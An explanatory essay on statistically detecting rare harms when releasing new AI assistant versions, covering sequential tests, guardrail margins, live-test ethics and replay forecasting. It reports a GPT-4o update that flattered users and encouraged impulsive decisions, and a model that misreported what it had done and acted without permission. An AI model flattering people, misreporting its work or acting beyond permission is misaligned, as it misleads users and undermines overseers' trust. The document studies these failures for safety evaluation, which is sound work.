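The assumption is reasonable at Pinterest because most experiments there change which posts people see without changing the posts. Even so, Xu and colleagues warn that the same score can mean different things in different parts of the platform, such as art and home decor. But a new assistant writes new responses, so the content differs between the arms.

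If the score uses only the user's message, the surrogate will show almost no difference between versions, however badly the new model answers, because both arms receive the same kinds of messages and so have the same bucket shares. A score that uses the response can differ between versions, but the surrogate may still miss a real change in harm or show a false one. Suppose version B has the same flagged share as A, but 1.6% of its flagged responses are harmful instead of 0.8%. The surrogate gives 10 harmful turns per 100,000 for both versions, while B's true rate is 18. Suppose instead that B discusses suicide more openly but just as safely, which doubles the flagged share to 2% without adding any harm. The surrogate then gives 18 for B, while the true rate is still 10.

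Labelling a small sample from each new model can test whether the calibration still holds. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes this check and tests it on 4,961 prompts with five versions of a system. With trusted labels for 5% of the data, the method ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time at a fourteenth of the cost. One deliberately adversarial version failed the check, so the method did not estimate its level.

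For rare harms, checking 5% of 4,961 turns is far too little. Those 248 turns would almost certainly contain no harmful ones, and even 248 flagged turns would contain only about two. Detecting a doubling of the harm rate among flagged turns from 0.8% would take about 2,900 labelled flags from each arm, which is feasible. Detecting a doubling among unflagged turns, from 2 to 4 per 100,000, would take about 1.2 million labels per arm. Such a doubling would raise the total harm rate by 20%, which a direct comparison would need 4.3 million labels per arm to detect. The check therefore needs fewer labels than a direct comparison, but it cancels more than a quarter of the reduction in labelling that the surrogate provided.

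The surrogate is more reliable when both arms use the same model and the experiment changes only who uses it or what they ask. For example, a redesigned home screen might draw in more people who want to talk about their mental health. The model would answer a given kind of message as before, so a calibration based on users' messages should still hold, and the shift in bucket shares could be used to estimate the additional harm.

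## How can a rollout be watched continuously without raising false alarms?

Developers usually release a new version gradually, to a small share of users first and then to more. They want to stop early if the new version is more harmful, so they have to check the counts every day or every hour. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because its 5% false alarm rate applies only to a single analysis at a sample size fixed in advance. Each additional check raises the overall probability of a false alarm.

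*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the resulting error rates for two equally good treatments, tested at the 5% level after each of several equal batches of patients:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Ten looks give a false alarm 19% of the time. Ten independent tests would give one 40% of the time, but the rate is lower here because each look reuses the data from the earlier ones. The rate keeps rising with more looks, and with unlimited looks a false alarm is certain. The table assumes normally distributed outcomes, but yes-or-no outcomes behave similarly. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports error rates above 8% for two looks and above 11% for four.

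In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report that developers at Netflix repeatedly ran tests designed for a single use because they wanted to catch faulty software early. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) argue in *Always Valid Inference* that such users are right to want early detection, and that the statistics should change to accommodate repeated checks.

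### Evidence that can be checked at any time

An anytime-valid test replaces the p-value with a running measure of evidence, which starts at 1 and changes with each observation. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a common explanation, in which this measure is the wealth of a gambler who bets that the two versions differ. The odds make the bets fair if the versions are the same, so in that case no strategy for choosing bets from past results makes money on average.

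This limits how often the gambler can get rich by luck. Suppose the gambler starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20. If the chance of ever reaching 20 is *P*, the average final wealth is at least 20 × *P*. In a fair game that average can't exceed 1, so *P* is at most 1 in 20. An analyst who stops the rollout when the evidence reaches 20 therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, no matter how many times they check. For a false alarm rate of at most 1%, the threshold is 100.

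Confidence intervals have an anytime-valid counterpart, called a confidence sequence, which contains the true value at every look with 95% probability. Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, derive one for event counts. In its simplest version, after *k* harmful turns it contains every expected count *L* for which

*k*! × e^*L* ÷ (1 + *L*)^(*k* + 1) ≤ 20

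For 8 harmful turns in 100,000, the exact interval for a single look runs from 3.5 to 15.8 per 100,000. The anytime-valid interval runs from 1.9 to 19.6, which is 44% wider. If there are no harmful turns in *n*, the upper limit rises from 3.7 ÷ *n* for a single look to 4.7 ÷ *n* for the anytime-valid interval. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) reports similar widening for averages in general, with intervals less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

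### Tests that count only harmful turns

For rare harms, the test can leave out the harmless turns. If both arms have equal traffic and the same harm rate, the next harmful turn is equally likely to come from either arm. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, build a test on this fact. It remains valid when the overall rate of harm changes, for example at weekends or after a news event, as long as both arms' rates change by the same factor.

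If the old version has produced *a* harmful turns and the new one *b*, the evidence that the rates differ is

*E* = 2^(*a* + *b*) × B(*a* + *α*, *b* + *β*) ÷ B(*α*, *β*)

B is the beta function, and *α* and *β* describe a prior distribution for the old version's share of the harmful turns. Setting both to 1 makes every share equally likely beforehand, and the formula becomes

*E* = 2^(*a* + *b*) × *a*! × *b*! ÷ (*a* + *b* + 1)!

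This is equivalent to a betting strategy in which a gambler, before each harmful turn, gives the new version a probability of (*b* + 1) ÷ (*a* + *b* + 2) of being its source. The turn then multiplies the evidence by twice the probability the gambler gave to the arm it came from. After 5 harmful turns in the old arm and 15 in the new one, the gambler's probability for the new version is 16 ÷ 22. Another harmful turn from the new version would multiply the evidence by 1.45, and one from the old version would multiply it by 0.55. If the coin is fair, these two factors average exactly 1.

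Counts of 5 and 15 give evidence of about 3.2, so the rollout continues. A single test planned for 20 events would have given a p-value of 0.04 and stopped it. Counts of 5 and 20 give about 24, which is enough to stop. The table compares the two standards for other counts:

| Harmful turns in the old version | In the new version, to stop after one planned look | In the new version, to stop at any time |
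|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 11 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 23 | 29 |
| 30 | 49 | 60 |

Continuous checking thus requires roughly 20% to 40% more harmful turns in the new version.

Johari and colleagues compared how long sequential and fixed tests take, using more than 40,000 past A/B tests from a commercial platform. Their sequential test sometimes needed two to three times as many observations as a fixed test planned with perfect knowledge of the effect. When the fixed test was planned using an estimate of the effect that was off by 30% or 50%, the sequential test was typically much shorter. Nobody knows in advance how much worse a new assistant will be, so the second comparison seems closer to a real rollout.

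### Netflix's playback bugs

Netflix uses sequential tests in canary tests, where a random group of users gets a new version of the app before everyone else. The app sends a message to a central log whenever a film or programme starts playing. In one test, a bug stopped playback on several kinds of device, so the new version sent fewer messages. Lindon and colleagues report that their sequential test detected the drop in about 11 seconds, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The company's earlier tests would have taken 30 minutes or more.

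Lindon and Malek describe an even faster detection at an unnamed streaming company. A bug affected about 60% of devices, and their count-based test found it in less than a second. The engineers then aborted the release.

Lindon and Kallus give an example closer to harm reports. New code meant to speed up playback caused it to crash instead, and customers who received the code began calling support. The test detected the increase in calls almost immediately.

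These tests were fast because the events were frequent and the bugs had large effects. Harmful answers are much rarer, and a judge has to label them before they can be counted.

### How long detection takes

When the rates differ, the evidence eventually grows exponentially. If the old version produces *λ*A harmful turns a day and the new one *λ*B, Lindon and Kallus show that the logarithm of the evidence grows in the long run by

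*λ*A × ln(2*λ*A ÷ (*λ*A + *λ*B)) + *λ*B × ln(2*λ*B ÷ (*λ*A + *λ*B))

per day. The evidence has to reach 20, and ln 20 is about 3.0, so dividing 3.0 by the growth rate gives a rough detection time. For a doubling, each harmful turn adds 0.057 on average, so detection takes about 53 harmful turns in total.

This estimate is optimistic for the test with a uniform prior, because that gambler loses money while learning how far the coin is from fair. If harmful turns arrive at exactly two to one, the evidence reaches 20 only at 30 against 60. A gambler who bets from the start that the new version causes two thirds of the harm avoids this loss, but is slower to detect much smaller or larger changes. The table gives both times for a doubling, with a million judged turns per arm per day:

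| Old version's harm rate | Harmful turns a day (old, new) | Test tuned to a doubling | Test with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per 100,000 | 50, 100 | 8 hours | 14 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1, 0.2 | 176 days | 300 days |

A doubling of the more common harm typically shows up within a day, but a doubling of the rarer one takes roughly half a year to detect, even with the tuned test. Chance can change these times a lot. By a rough calculation, half of all tuned tests would detect the doubling of the rarer harm within about five months, but a fifth would still be running after nine months. A fixed test with 80% power would take 235 days.

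Small changes take much longer to detect than large ones. With a uniform prior, a 20% rise from 5 per 100,000 takes about two weeks. A tenfold rise from a much lower rate, 1 in 10 million, could be detected after 11 days, when the old version has produced 1 harmful turn and the new one 11.

As with a fixed test, the number of harmful turns needed to detect an increase doesn't depend on how rare the harm is. With a uniform prior, the new version has typically caused 60 of them by the time a doubling is detected, 30 more than the old version. That may be acceptable for mildly bad advice, but if each event is a death or a serious crime, the monitoring has failed long before the evidence reaches 20.

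### When the coin isn't fair

The test assumes that each harmful turn is a separate coin toss, which is false when one user produces a burst of them. Suppose each affected user produces five in quick succession. If random assignment puts the first two affected users in the same arm, which happens half the time, the counts are 0 and 10. The evidence is then 93, which raises a false alarm even though the versions are equally safe.

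The developer can prevent this by counting each user only once, at their first harmful turn. Random assignment makes that user equally likely to be in either arm, so the test's assumption of a fair coin holds again. The test then compares how many people are affected, so it would miss a version that harms the same number of people more often. The test also takes longer because repeated harmful turns no longer count.

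People may need days to confirm what a judge has flagged, and the new version keeps running in the meantime. In the first row of the table, a two-day delay means about 100 additional harmful turns. The test remains valid if the delay is the same in both arms. But if the new version writes longer answers that take reviewers longer to read, its confirmed cases arrive late and the rollout looks safer than it is. One remedy is to analyse only turns up to a cutoff date, after reviewers have finished all of them in both arms. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends anytime-valid methods for monitoring systems whose true outcomes become known late, but notes that nobody had yet applied these methods to evidence for AI governance.

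Rollouts also rarely split traffic equally. If the new version gets 10% of traffic, a harmful turn has a 10% chance of coming from it when the rates are equal, so each bet has to use those odds. For a share *q*, the evidence with a uniform prior is

*E* = *a*! × *b*! ÷ (*a* + *b* + 1)! ÷ ((1 − *q*)^*a* × *q*^*b*)

Lindon and Malek suggest concentrating the prior around the expected share when large differences are unlikely.

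Sending a smaller share of traffic to the new version delays detection but exposes fewer people. With two million turns a day in total, the tuned test detects a doubling from 5 per 100,000 in about 21 hours at a 10% share, compared with 8 hours at an even split. By then the new version has answered about 180,000 turns instead of 350,000 and caused about 9 additional harmful turns instead of 18. Starting with a small share is clearly worth the delay for a common harm, but for a harm of 1 in 10 million, detection takes more than a year instead of half a year.

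The share *q* should be the new version's share of judged turns, because its share of users can be misleading. If users of the new version write 20% more messages, they will receive 20% more harmful answers even if the harm rate per turn is the same. A test based on the share of users would eventually stop the rollout. Stopping may be right if the developer cares about harm per person, but the test result isn't evidence that the answers have become worse.

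Lindon and Malek also apply their test to the number of users in each arm. If the new version was supposed to get 10% of users but has significantly more or fewer, there is probably a bug in the assignment or the data, and the harm comparison can't be trusted.

The share can also change during the rollout. In *Always-On Experimentation*, Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues (2026) develop tests for experiments in which versions are added and removed. They divide the experiment into stages and randomise again at the start of each. A developer can base each stage's shares on earlier results, but has to keep them fixed within the stage.

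### Watching many kinds of harm

A developer will want to watch for self-harm, delusions, fabricated facts and many other harms at once. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Johari and colleagues show that the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among the tests, also works for anytime-valid tests. Each test then has a 0.25% false alarm rate, which raises its threshold from 20 to 400.

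Because the evidence grows exponentially, this twentyfold increase only doubles the detection time, from 8 hours to 17 for a common harm and from half a year to about a year for the 1-in-10-million harm.

The developer doesn't have to divide the 5% equally. Giving half to one especially grave harm lowers the threshold for that harm to 40, so the tuned test would detect a doubling from 1 in 10 million in about seven months. The other 19 harms share the remaining 2.5% and each have a threshold of 760, which delays detection only slightly if they are common.

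The developer could instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. This is less strict, so it suits a team that investigates every alarm and can tolerate some false ones. Sandoval and colleagues use it because the number of versions in their experiments isn't known in advance. Johari and colleagues warn that the standard procedure for independent tests can exceed its stated rate when users choose when to stop, and they prove that a more conservative version stays within the stated rate.

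### A few planned looks

Medical trials usually handle repeated looks with a group-sequential design, which sets the number of looks in advance and uses a significance threshold stricter than 5% at each one. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes the two classic versions. Pocock's uses the same threshold for the standardised difference at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's requires much stronger evidence at the early looks.

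*Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the protocol of an intensive care trial, uses an O'Brien–Fleming design based on event counts. It plans analyses after 90, 180 and 270 deaths, with significance levels of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%. A trial with a single analysis would require 263 deaths, so the two interim analyses increase the number of deaths required by less than 3%.

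That requires much less data than continuous monitoring, but the design has most of its power at the end. A fixed test for a doubling needs about 72 harmful turns across both arms, so the first of three looks would come at 24. At the 0.15% level, the rollout would stop there only if the old version had 3 or fewer of those turns and the new one had 21 or more. The anytime-valid test with a uniform prior would already stop at 4 in the old version and 18 in the new one. Pocock's design is less strict at the first look, but neither design can raise an alarm between looks.

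In *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, a guide for the music service Spotify, Schultzberg and Ankargren advise choosing a test partly by whether data arrive in batches or continuously. If a judge labels each day's turns overnight, an anytime-valid test, which can stop at any moment, has little advantage over a group-sequential design, which has a few planned looks. The group-sequential design may well be the better choice for a two-week rollout and a fairly common harm. An anytime-valid test is more useful when the length of the rollout is unknown or the developer may want to extend it.

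Anytime-valid tests may never end. If the versions are equally safe, the evidence will probably never reach 20. Lindon and colleagues therefore add a second rule, which stops the test when the confidence sequence shows that any difference is smaller than a tolerance the developer has chosen.

### Sequential tests on language models

Richter and colleagues used an anytime-valid test to detect changes in a language model's behaviour. They gave the same prompts to an approved model and a later version, and a classifier scored the toxicity of each response. A small neural network learned from earlier scores how to bet on the next ones. The user can set a tolerance so that small changes don't cause an alarm.

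The method was tested on three open models whose safety training was removed by fine-tuning, with ten versions of each saved along the way. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time with up to 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples to detect the more toxic ones. When each original model was compared with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

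Detection took only hundreds of prompts in many cases because toxicity scores vary continuously, so a change in tone can affect the scores of nearly all responses, and because the prompts came from a collection made for studying toxic text. If the classifier only labelled responses as harmful or harmless, a pair of harmless responses would leave the evidence unchanged when the tolerance is zero. Detection of rare harms in ordinary traffic would then be delayed until harmful turns appeared, as it is with the count-based test.

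Other work monitors a single response or conversation while the model is producing it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared sequential tests with a simple rule that raises an alarm when a safety score falls below a calibrated threshold. The simple rule detected about as many failures and generally raised the alarm earlier. But a false alarm rate that is tolerable for a test of a whole rollout is far too high when applied to each conversation. At 5%, one of the levels tested, the monitor would interrupt 1 in 20 harmless conversations.

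*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) aims to keep the failure rate among a model's released outputs below a limit at all times. It argues that a burst of failures in the first thousand outputs already breaches the contract with the customer, even if the average over the next hundred thousand is acceptable. It also warns that when a model learns from feedback during deployment, a test calibrated on the model's earlier behaviour loses its guarantee.

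Once a rollout has given everyone the new version, there is no second arm to compare it with. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this stage as change-point detection, in which a monitor tracks a stream of measurements and raises an alarm when their distribution seems to have changed. Such an alarm can't show whether the model or its users changed, but leaving 1% of traffic on the old version would preserve a randomised comparison. With two million judged turns a day, the tuned test could still detect in about ten days that the new version's harm rate was twice the old version's rate of 5 per 100,000.

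## How should a harm rate count in the decision to launch?

A rollout that has raised no alarm may be safe, or it may have produced too little data to raise one. Before a full launch, the developer has to decide how much additional harm it would accept and how sure it must be that the true increase is smaller. Companies that run many A/B tests use guardrail metrics for this. Microsoft recommends computing them in every experiment on a product so that regressions always show. At Spotify, 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the mobile home screen in 2025, and the company sets the required guardrails centrally so that no team can skip them by accident.

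### Evidence of harm and evidence of safety

Spotify's lesson *Guardrail metrics with non-inferiority margins* describes two ways to test a guardrail. A deterioration test allows the launch unless there is evidence that the new version is worse. A non-inferiority test allows the launch only if there is evidence that the new version is not worse by more than a set margin.

Suppose that in an A/B test with 1 million turns per arm, the old version produces 50 harmful turns and the new one produces 55. The standard error of the difference is about 10, so a difference of 5 could easily be due to chance and the new version passes the deterioration test. But the one-sided 95% upper limit is 22 additional harmful turns per million, a rise of 44%. If the margin is 20%, the new version fails the non-inferiority test.

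The number of turns needed for a non-inferiority test is

*n* per arm = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.645 + 0.84)² ÷ *δ*²

where *p* is the old version's harm rate and *δ* is the margin. The 1.645 replaces 1.96 because the test is one-sided, and the 0.84 gives an equally safe version an 80% chance of passing. At 5 per 100,000, ruling out a 20% rise takes about 6.2 million turns per arm. With the clustering in the earlier example (50 turns per user and a correlation of 0.05), it takes 21 million.

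The table shows what happens with other amounts of traffic, at the same harm rate and with independent turns:

| Turns per arm | Chance that a version with 20% more harm passes a deterioration test | Chance that an equally safe version passes a non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 87% | 14% |
| 1 million | 76% | 26% |
| 6.2 million | 23% | 80% |
| 13.7 million | 3% | 98% |

With 300,000 turns per arm, a version with 20% more harm passes the deterioration test almost as often as a safe one, so passing is little evidence of safety. A team could even improve its chances of passing by collecting less data. The non-inferiority test removes this incentive, because a version with 20% more harm passes only 5% of the time, however small the experiment, and collecting less data makes a safe version more likely to fail.

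### When every guardrail must pass

An assistant needs a guardrail for each kind of harm, which changes the error rates of the decision as a whole. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule that Spotify uses. It recommends launching a change only if all of these hold:

- at least one success metric has significantly improved;
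- every guardrail metric has passed its non-inferiority test;
- no metric has significantly deteriorated;
- no check on the experiment itself has failed, such as the check that users were split in the intended proportions.

If there are several success metrics, they need the Bonferroni correction described earlier, because an improvement in any one of them can justify a launch. Guardrails don't need it, because a version that breaches one passes that guardrail's test at most 5% of the time, and further guardrails can only make a launch less likely.

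Requiring a version to pass every guardrail lowers the chance of launching a good one. If ten guardrails are independent and each has 80% power, an equally safe version passes all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the permitted probability of rejecting a good version among the guardrails. With ten guardrails, each gets 2% instead of 20%, so 2.05 replaces 0.84 in the formula and the test needs about 13.7 million turns per arm. Adding a success metric would make each share smaller and raise this to 14 million. In a simulation with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent, a good change passed the launch rule 26% of the time without any corrections and 86% of the time with them.

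The rarest harm determines the size of the test. If one of the ten guardrails covers a harm that occurs in 1 in 10 million turns, ruling out a 20% rise in it takes 6.8 billion turns per arm. Schultzberg and colleagues observe that experimenters often leave a metric out of the guardrails because it would require too large a sample. They argue that if experimenters still consider that metric when deciding whether to launch, leaving it out only means managing the risk badly.

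Deterioration tests need a correction for false alarms, since any one of them can block the launch. Dividing a 5% false-alarm rate among ten tests reduces the chance of detecting a 20% rise in the harm rate, with 6.2 million turns per arm, from 77% to 42%. That reduction may be acceptable for a recommendation on a home screen, but for a serious harm a developer might reasonably keep the full 5% for each test and investigate more false alarms.

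The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. With 30 million turns per arm, suppose the old version has 1,500 harmful turns and the new one has 1,620. The 8% rise is statistically significant, but its upper limit of 14% is still within a 20% margin. Spotify's rule blocks the launch. Schultzberg and colleagues defend running both tests because doing so protects against margins that are larger than necessary.

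### How large a margin

Spotify's lesson advises experimenters to ask what decline the business can accept and what margin is realistic given the metric's noise and the expected sample. For harms, these two considerations conflict. The more serious a harm is, the smaller the acceptable margin, but serious harms tend to be rare, and a rare harm can only be tested against a wide relative margin.

A margin can be relative or absolute. For a service with a billion turns a day, a 20% rise in the self-harm rate that Williams and colleagues measured would mean 7,400 more harmful turns a day, and a 20% rise in fabricated facts would mean 645,000 more. An absolute margin of 1 per 100,000 would allow 10,000 more a day in either category, a rise of 27% for self-harm but only 0.3% for fabricated facts. The limit for fabricated facts is probably stricter than anyone needs. For a harm that occurs in 1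 in 10 million turns, the same margin would allow a hundredfold rise, and a new version could pass with 300,000 turns and no harmful ones.

It seems better to base the margin on severity, with the developer deciding how many additional cases a day of each kind of harm would be tolerable and dividing that number by the daily number of turns. The resulting margin will often be too small to test. If the developer would accept 1,000 additional cases a day of a harm that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 turns, the margin is 0.1 per 100,000 and the test needs 620 million turns per arm. The developer then has to rely on other evidence for that harm. A wider margin could make the test feasible, but the test would no longer show whether the increase in harm is tolerable.

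Labelling mistakes make a non-inferiority test too easy to pass, because they can hide an increase in harm. In an ordinary A/B test, hiding a difference works against the new version, which has to show an improvement. The judge in the earlier example measured 109 harmful turns per 100,000 when the true rate was 10, because most of its flags were false. A 20% margin on the measured rate would let the true rate rise from 10 to 34. The margin should therefore apply to harm that people have confirmed, with separate checks that the judge's recall is the same in both arms.

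Small increases can also add up over successive releases. With 6.2 million turns per arm and a 20% margin, a version with 10% more harm passes about a third of the time, and five such launches would raise the rate by 61%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) shows a similar decline. On deliberately difficult conversations, the share of acceptable responses in the category for sexual content involving minors was 92.4% for GPT-5.1 Instant, 90.8% for GPT-5.2, 84.5% for GPT-5.3 and 81.0% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI tested each category for a significant change only from GPT-5.3, and the drop from 84.5% to 81.0% was not significant. The scores recovered after a later update, but a comparison with the best earlier version, or a fixed ceiling on the harm rate, would have detected the decline sooner.

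In the same card, OpenAI calls GPT-5.5 Instant "comparable" to its predecessor in hate content, although the failure rate rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. OpenAI uses "comparable" to mean that the difference was not statistically significant. A deterioration test applies the same criterion, so even a near doubling of the failure rate can pass when the set of conversations is small.

### Averages that hide a grave category

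Using one total harm rate would avoid the problem of many guardrails, but the total can fall while the gravest harm rises, as in the earlier example with severity levels. At the rates Williams and colleagues measured, a new version that fabricated 5% less and gave four times as many harmful answers about self-harm would lower the total for the two categories from 326 to 321 per 100,000. Weighting by severity would make the total rise in this case, but a large enough improvement in a mild category could still offset a deterioration in a grave one. A rule that every guardrail must pass prevents such offsetting.

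OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) shows how an average can hide worse results in individual categories. The model's average score on disallowed content was between those of its two predecessors, but it did worse than both on sexual content and worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm. On one test of health conversations, its overall score fell by only half a point, while its performance at asking for context before referring someone to a doctor fell by 10.1%.

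### What a live test costs the people in it

A live test can only measure a harm by letting it happen. The table gives the cost of ruling out a rise from 5 per 100,000, if the new version turns out to be exactly that much worse:

| Rise to rule out | Turns per arm | Additional harmful turns during the test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 250,000 | 12 |
| 50% | 1 million | 25 |
| 20% | 6.2 million | 62 |
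| 10% | 25 million | 124 |

As in the earlier tests, the number of harmful turns doesn't depend on how rare the harm is. The information would justify twelve more invented citations, but not twelve more answers that help someone plan a suicide. If the harm is help with a biological weapon, the victims include people who never used the assistant and had no say in the test. Evidence about harms like these has to be gathered before the release.

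OpenAI seems to have applied this reasoning to cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said in August 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. It expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. As in a non-inferiority test, nobody had to show that the model was dangerous before the company held it back.

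A live test is also hard to justify when the developer already has good reason to think the new version is worse in a serious category of harm. Medical researchers randomise patients only while they are unsure which treatment is better, and a clear regression in offline tests can remove that kind of uncertainty about a new model. Chatbot users usually don't know they are in an experiment, either. Asking for volunteers would solve the consent problem, but volunteers may use the assistant differently from everyone else. The developer could instead replay past conversations with the new model, which would not expose any users to its harmful outputs.

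A serious argument on the other side is that the old version is harmful too. At a billion turns a day and 5 harmful turns per 100,000, it produces 50,000 harmful turns daily. If the new version is 20% safer, each day of delay causes 10,000 extra harmful turns, far more than any of the tests in the table. And if the developer is going to launch anyway, skipping the test protects no one, since everyone gets the untested version at once. I think this argument is right for common and fairly mild harms, but it fails for harms so grave that a single case is unacceptable.

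### Stages and stopping rules

A developer can limit the exposure by releasing the new version in stages, with a stricter test at each one. Based on the table above, it might rule out a doubling of the harm rate with the first 250,000 turns, a 50% rise by 1 million and a 20% rise by 6.2 million, before giving the version to everyone. An equally safe version has to pass every stage, so the developer needs to divide the miss probability among stages as well as guardrails.

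Within each stage, a sequential deterioration test can stop the rollout early, while the non-inferiority test runs only at the end. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated this combination with 100 interim checks and found that the early stops only slightly reduced an equally good version's chance of passing, from 80.1% to 79.3%.

Unequal arms reduce exposure to the new version here too. If the old version's arm is twice as large as the new one's, ruling out a 20% rise in the harm rate takes 4.6 million turns from the new version instead of 6.2 million, and the total number of labels rises by only about 12%.

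The users in the first stage need not be chosen at random. In June 2026, OpenAI began a release with a preview for a small group of trusted partners. Such a group can discover unexpected failures, but its harm rate is weak evidence of the rate among the public. The stopping rule should also allow for the time it takes to withdraw a version, because users keep receiving its answers until the previous version is restored.

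### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All of this assumes that someone measures the harm. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

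The update then went through the usual review. Offline tests generally looked good. In a small A/B test, which tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, people seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable test results over their impressions and launched the update.

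The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. The full rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the A/B tests overrule the testers. He has a point, but the A/B test had a deeper problem than its weight in the decision. People tend to like being flattered, so the metric meant to show whether the update was good may have improved because of the same behaviour that made the update harmful. More traffic would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer, and better variance reduction and stricter error rates would not have helped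 either, because a guardrail covers only what someone has chosen to measure.

### Launch rules since then

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its deployment process and planned an optional early testing phase for some releases.

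Other harms remained unmeasured for longer. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, so no earlier launch decision could have taken these scores into account. The test cases were deliberately difficult, and ChatGPT's default model from August gave acceptable responses in only 51% of those for emotional reliance and 27% of those for psychosis or mania.

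A month later, OpenAI began reporting harm rates from A/B tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) warns that these measurements have "wide error bars" because bad responses are extremely rare and the tests are fairly small. GPT-5.1 Instant appeared worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, though with low statistical confidence, and OpenAI launched it while continuing to investigate. A non-inferiority rule with a tight margin would probably have blocked the launch, but with so little data, the same rule would have blocked most safe models too.

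The release of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August 2026 was a harder case. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in simulated conversations with adversarial users, the share of responses that broke the self-harm policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant increase. But OpenAI "did not observe an increase" in undesirable self-harm responses during online experiments, so it launched the model and promised to monitor it and investigate the discrepancy. The cards for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant contain almost the same sentence.

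How reassuring this is depends on the size of the experiment, but the statement gives no sample size or margin. If the rate in live traffic had also tripled, from 3.7 to 11.1 per 100,000, a test with 500,000 turns per arm would almost certainly have detected it, while one with 100,000 would have missed it about half the time. With an upper confidence limit for the increase, readers could tell which of these cases is closer to the truth.

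In early 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to follow progress, and they did not directly block launches. In September 2026, it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas of internal testing: it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking for permission.

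## Can replaying past conversations predict the harm rate before release?

In a replay, the new model writes the next response in conversations that people had with the old one. Williams and colleagues turned this into a method for forecasting harm rates, which they call deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
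2. Have the new model write the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and write grading instructions for any that turn up.
4. Freeze the instructions for every category, have a judge apply them, and use the share of responses it flags as the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same instructions to live traffic and compare the results.

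The same judge labels the outputs used for both the forecast and the measured outcome, so its mistakes partly cancel when the two are compared. The forecast can therefore match the outcome even when both are far from the true harm rate.

The method replaces only one response per conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

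### The data and the preregistered forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 each came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer. Besides temporary chats and the other exclusions mentioned earlier, the sample left out conversations by OpenAI employees and those with the coding agent Codex.

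For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, with GPT-5 Thinking as the judge. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

The table shows some of the results, per 100,000 turns:

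| Category | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
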